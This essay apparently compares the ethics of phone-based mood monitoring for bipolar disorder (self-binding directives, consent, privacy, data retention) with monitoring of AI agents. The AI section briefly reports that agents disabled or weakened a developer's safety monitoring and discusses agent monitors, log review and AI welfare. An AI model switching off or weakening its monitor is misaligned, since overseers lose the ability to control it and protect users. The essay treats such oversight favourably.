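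A directive could list a sensor alarm as one of its signs, but the alarm would be weak evidence. Gergel and Owen criticise a Dutch directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory care for a woman with bipolar disorder if two of eight signs appeared. The signs included buying presents and inviting people to dinner, which people also do when they are well. SBAA-BD, the German trial of phone alarms, uses a similar rule of two out of eight measures, but its alarm leads only to a call from a psychiatrist.

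The requirement that the patient has lost capacity also limits how early anyone can compel treatment. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity, but those patients were already very ill. Early-warning monitoring is meant to give warning sooner, when many patients can probably still make their own decisions. Under this model, a patient at that point would have the right to refuse help or switch off the monitoring. The clinic could remind her of what she wrote when well, but it could not force her to comply.

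Some Ulysses contracts would bind the patient while she still has capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes this as the usual intention, since the patient is most likely still competent when the contract takes effect. Such a contract would let doctors act earlier, but it would also let them override a competent adult because of a decision she made months ago.

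### Arguments over Ulysses contracts

The main argument for these contracts is that they give patients more control. P already faces compulsory treatment, which comes after he has lost his possessions and damaged his relationships. A directive would let him decide when treatment starts and what it involves. Gergel and Owen argue that denying him this choice in the name of autonomy is self-contradictory.

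Critics ask why a person's wishes when well should outrank their wishes when manic. Gergel and Owen reply that P's lasting values are the ones he holds when well, which mania interrupts for a few months at a time. While manic, he still knows who he is and remembers his life, but he loses his usual concern for his safety and his family. This reply is most convincing for patients who, like P, regret what they did. But one respondent in a survey of people with bipolar disorder described being happy and productive when manic and making important progress in life.

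That survey is the largest source on what patients think. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, report that 77% of 932 people with bipolar disorder thought a self-binding statement was a good idea and 10% did not. Of the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82% were in favour, and most of these said that illness distorts their thinking. Among the 65 who were against, 40% said that their thinking when ill could still be valid (one wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human"), and about half raised practical problems.

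These figures probably overstate support for compulsory treatment. Only 5.6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed the survey, and respondents first read that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. They were then asked whether clinicians should respect a care plan even if the patient no longer agrees with it, with no mention of force or detention. Someone could say yes because she wants doctors to respect her refusal of a particular drug. But a third of those who gave reasons had experienced involuntary detention, so many of them knew what compulsory care involves.

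Smaller studies describe what patients hope to gain. In Potthoff, Finke and colleagues' *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022), people with bipolar disorder in Germany wanted early admission partly to avoid doing things they would later be ashamed of. They and their families were more critical of early compulsory medication than of early admission. Participants also worried that doctors might misjudge a patient's capacity or misuse a directive to increase coercion.

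The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who had one and 13 professionals. Several interviewees said that a directive could prevent compulsory care, because reminding patients of their own wishes sometimes persuades them to accept treatment. The researchers recruited the patients through their clinicians, so people with bad experiences may be missing from the sample. Few Dutch patients have a directive, and doctors rarely use one to compel care. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) report that legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, by which time an early warning has lost most of its value.

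England and Wales have chosen a weaker legal tool, the advance choice document. The *Mental Health Act 2025* defines it as a record, made by a person with capacity, of their decisions, wishes or feelings about future psychiatric care. According to *Five human rights changes in the Mental Health Act 2025*, an article by the human rights charity BIHR, clinicians would have to take the document into account when treating someone under the Act. They would not have to follow it. The relevant section did not come into force when the Act passed in December 2025.

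Monitoring could also make an episode worse. When manic, P sometimes believes the hospital is monitoring him through a device in his head. If his clinic really were tracking his phone, this could reinforce the belief, and he might stop trusting the people he had asked to help him. Kutcher and colleagues warn that continuous sensing could become a means of coercion where psychiatrists can treat people against their will. They recommend collecting only data of proven clinical value, which would rule out much of what phones currently record for research.

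### Insurers, employers and the police

A mood record that helps a psychiatrist could also interest an insurer setting a premium or an employer choosing whom to promote. Martinez-Martin and colleagues name both, along with the military and the criminal justice system, as possible users of predictions from such data. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, covers information collected in healthcare settings, but a wellness app that infers mood from typing speed may fall outside it. Experts in the consensus study *Ethical Development of Digital Phenotyping Tools for Mental Health Applications* were particularly concerned about gaps in current rules and the sale of personal data outside health systems.

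Patients distinguish between these audiences too. In *Prospective acceptability of digital phenotyping among pregnant and parenting people*, an interview study of people with opioid use disorder, participants broadly supported sensing by researchers they knew and trusted, but resented companies and government agencies using phone data without their consent.

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in Chatrie v. United States, a case in which police investigating a bank robbery had asked Google which phones were nearby. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the court held by six votes to three that people keep their expectation of privacy even if they opt into Google's location history. Police who obtain such records are therefore carrying out a search, which generally requires a warrant, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth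 Amendment protection*. The court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in this case was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

The same reasoning would probably protect location records held by a clinic or a research team. But police can still get them with a warrant, and the constitutional rule restrains only the government, not insurers or employers. A consent form therefore shouldn't promise that data will never be shared outside the study, unless some other law protects the records from a court order.

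### People who never signed

Monitoring one person also records others. A log of a patient's calls shows when her sister rang and how long they spoke, and a recording of a call may include the sister's voice. *Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer's?*, an article on home monitoring devices, raises the same problem for visitors and relatives, whom it calls "incidental users". The sister hasn't consented to the monitoring and may not know about it.

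Asking everyone who might ring a patient for consent isn't practical, so researchers have to limit the data they keep. They can count calls without storing the phone numbers, or have the phone measure the patient's speech and then delete the recording. But Martinez-Martin and colleagues note that even data without any words can reveal personal information.

### Consent and AI systems

An AI agent does not consent to monitoring in the clinical sense. A developer could ask a model whether it agrees, but the developer trained the model and can change its answer by retraining it. The model also can't withdraw, as a patient can by leaving a study or choosing another clinic. Clinical monitoring is meant to benefit the patient, even if it also helps her family, whereas monitoring an AI agent mainly protects users, the developer and anyone else the agent might harm.

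Consent doesn't secure an agent's cooperation either. Developers rely on training and on controls that keep the agent away from its monitors, but these can fail. OpenAI has disclosed that two agents disabled or weakened its safety monitoring. A clinic may have to accept a patient's decision to switch off her app, but a developer has good reason to stop an agent from switching off its monitor.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have enough agency to matter morally. *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (Long, Sebo and Sims, 2025) includes surveillance among the safety measures that would raise ethical questions if applied to humans or animals. Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) argues that robots are tools and that people should avoid building any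 to which they would owe obligations. Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in 2025 that there was "zero evidence" that current systems were conscious. Even if a model were conscious, monitoring would not necessarily harm it. Surveillance harms people partly through embarrassment, fear and the loss of control over what others know, and a model might experience none of these. Monitoring might even help protect a model that could suffer, by revealing signs of distress. The possibility that models have morally relevant interests is a reason to study how monitoring affects them, but it is currently a weak reason to monitor agents less if they can break into other people's computers.

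### The people in the logs

The people whose words appear in an agent's trajectory have the stronger claim to privacy. A user may describe an illness to a chatbot, or an employee may paste a colleague's appraisal into a writing assistant. If an agent sorts someone's inbox, its log can include messages from people who have never used the product, much as a patient's call record includes calls from her sister.

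Consent to monitoring often comes from someone other than the person being monitored. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that looks for problems such as misuse of tools and agents that abandon their assigned role. The service requires logs of the content of prompts and responses. It detects compatible agents automatically but analyses their logs only after the customer, the organisation that runs the agents, switches it on. The organisation's employees and clients, who write many of the prompts, learn about the monitoring only if the organisation tells them.

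Employees are in a weak position to refuse. OpenAI's coding-agent monitor covered nearly all of the company's internal coding traffic, so employees could hardly use the agents without being monitored. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* that employees can rarely consent freely because they may fear the consequences of refusing.

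European law therefore allows some uses of personal data without consent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation can use personal data for a legitimate interest, such as security, unless the interests of the people concerned override it. The organisation must still tell people what it is doing and keep the data no longer than necessary. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), whose rules take effect in stages, organisations that use a system classed as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must also inform workers before using such a system on them, but they don't have to ask permission. An ordinary coding assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk class.

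### Retention and human review

How long developers keep conversations depends on the product and on what monitoring finds. In 2025 OpenAI kept prompts and responses from its API for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, with exceptions for some approved business customers. Anthropic's 2025 policies for its consumer apps set retention at 30 days for deleted chats and five years for chats that users allowed it to train on. If its safety systems flagged a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic could keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

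Deleting conversations quickly protects users but makes slow changes harder to investigate. A developer that deletes them after 30 days can't reread conversations from January when a problem appears in June. A reasonable compromise is to keep the scores longer than the text, because a control chart needs only the scores. But if the chart raises an alarm, reviewers will have no old conversations to compare with the new ones.

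A court can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September. Many of the affected users had no part in the lawsuit and had deleted their chats believing the company would soon erase them.

Human review is a further intrusion, because many people mind a stranger reading their words more than a program scoring them. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it sent conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who could refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. At that time the company did not refer cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. A manic user who makes threats in a chat could therefore be reported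 to the police through a system she never agreed to as a form of psychiatric monitoring.

False alarms also harm privacy. If employees of the invented company read all of its roughly 10,000 false alarms, they will see the private work of thousands of people who did nothing wrong. A second automated check would therefore protect users' privacy as well as save reviewers' time.

A developer can use its own prompts to check whether a model has changed, without reading anyone's private text. But such checks can't show what an agent did with a particular customer's files. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a system for studying broader trends. It uses a language model to summarise conversations, remove private details and group similar ones, and analysts see only groups that include enough different users. This protects individuals, but a single harmful run could be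 too unusual to appear in any group.
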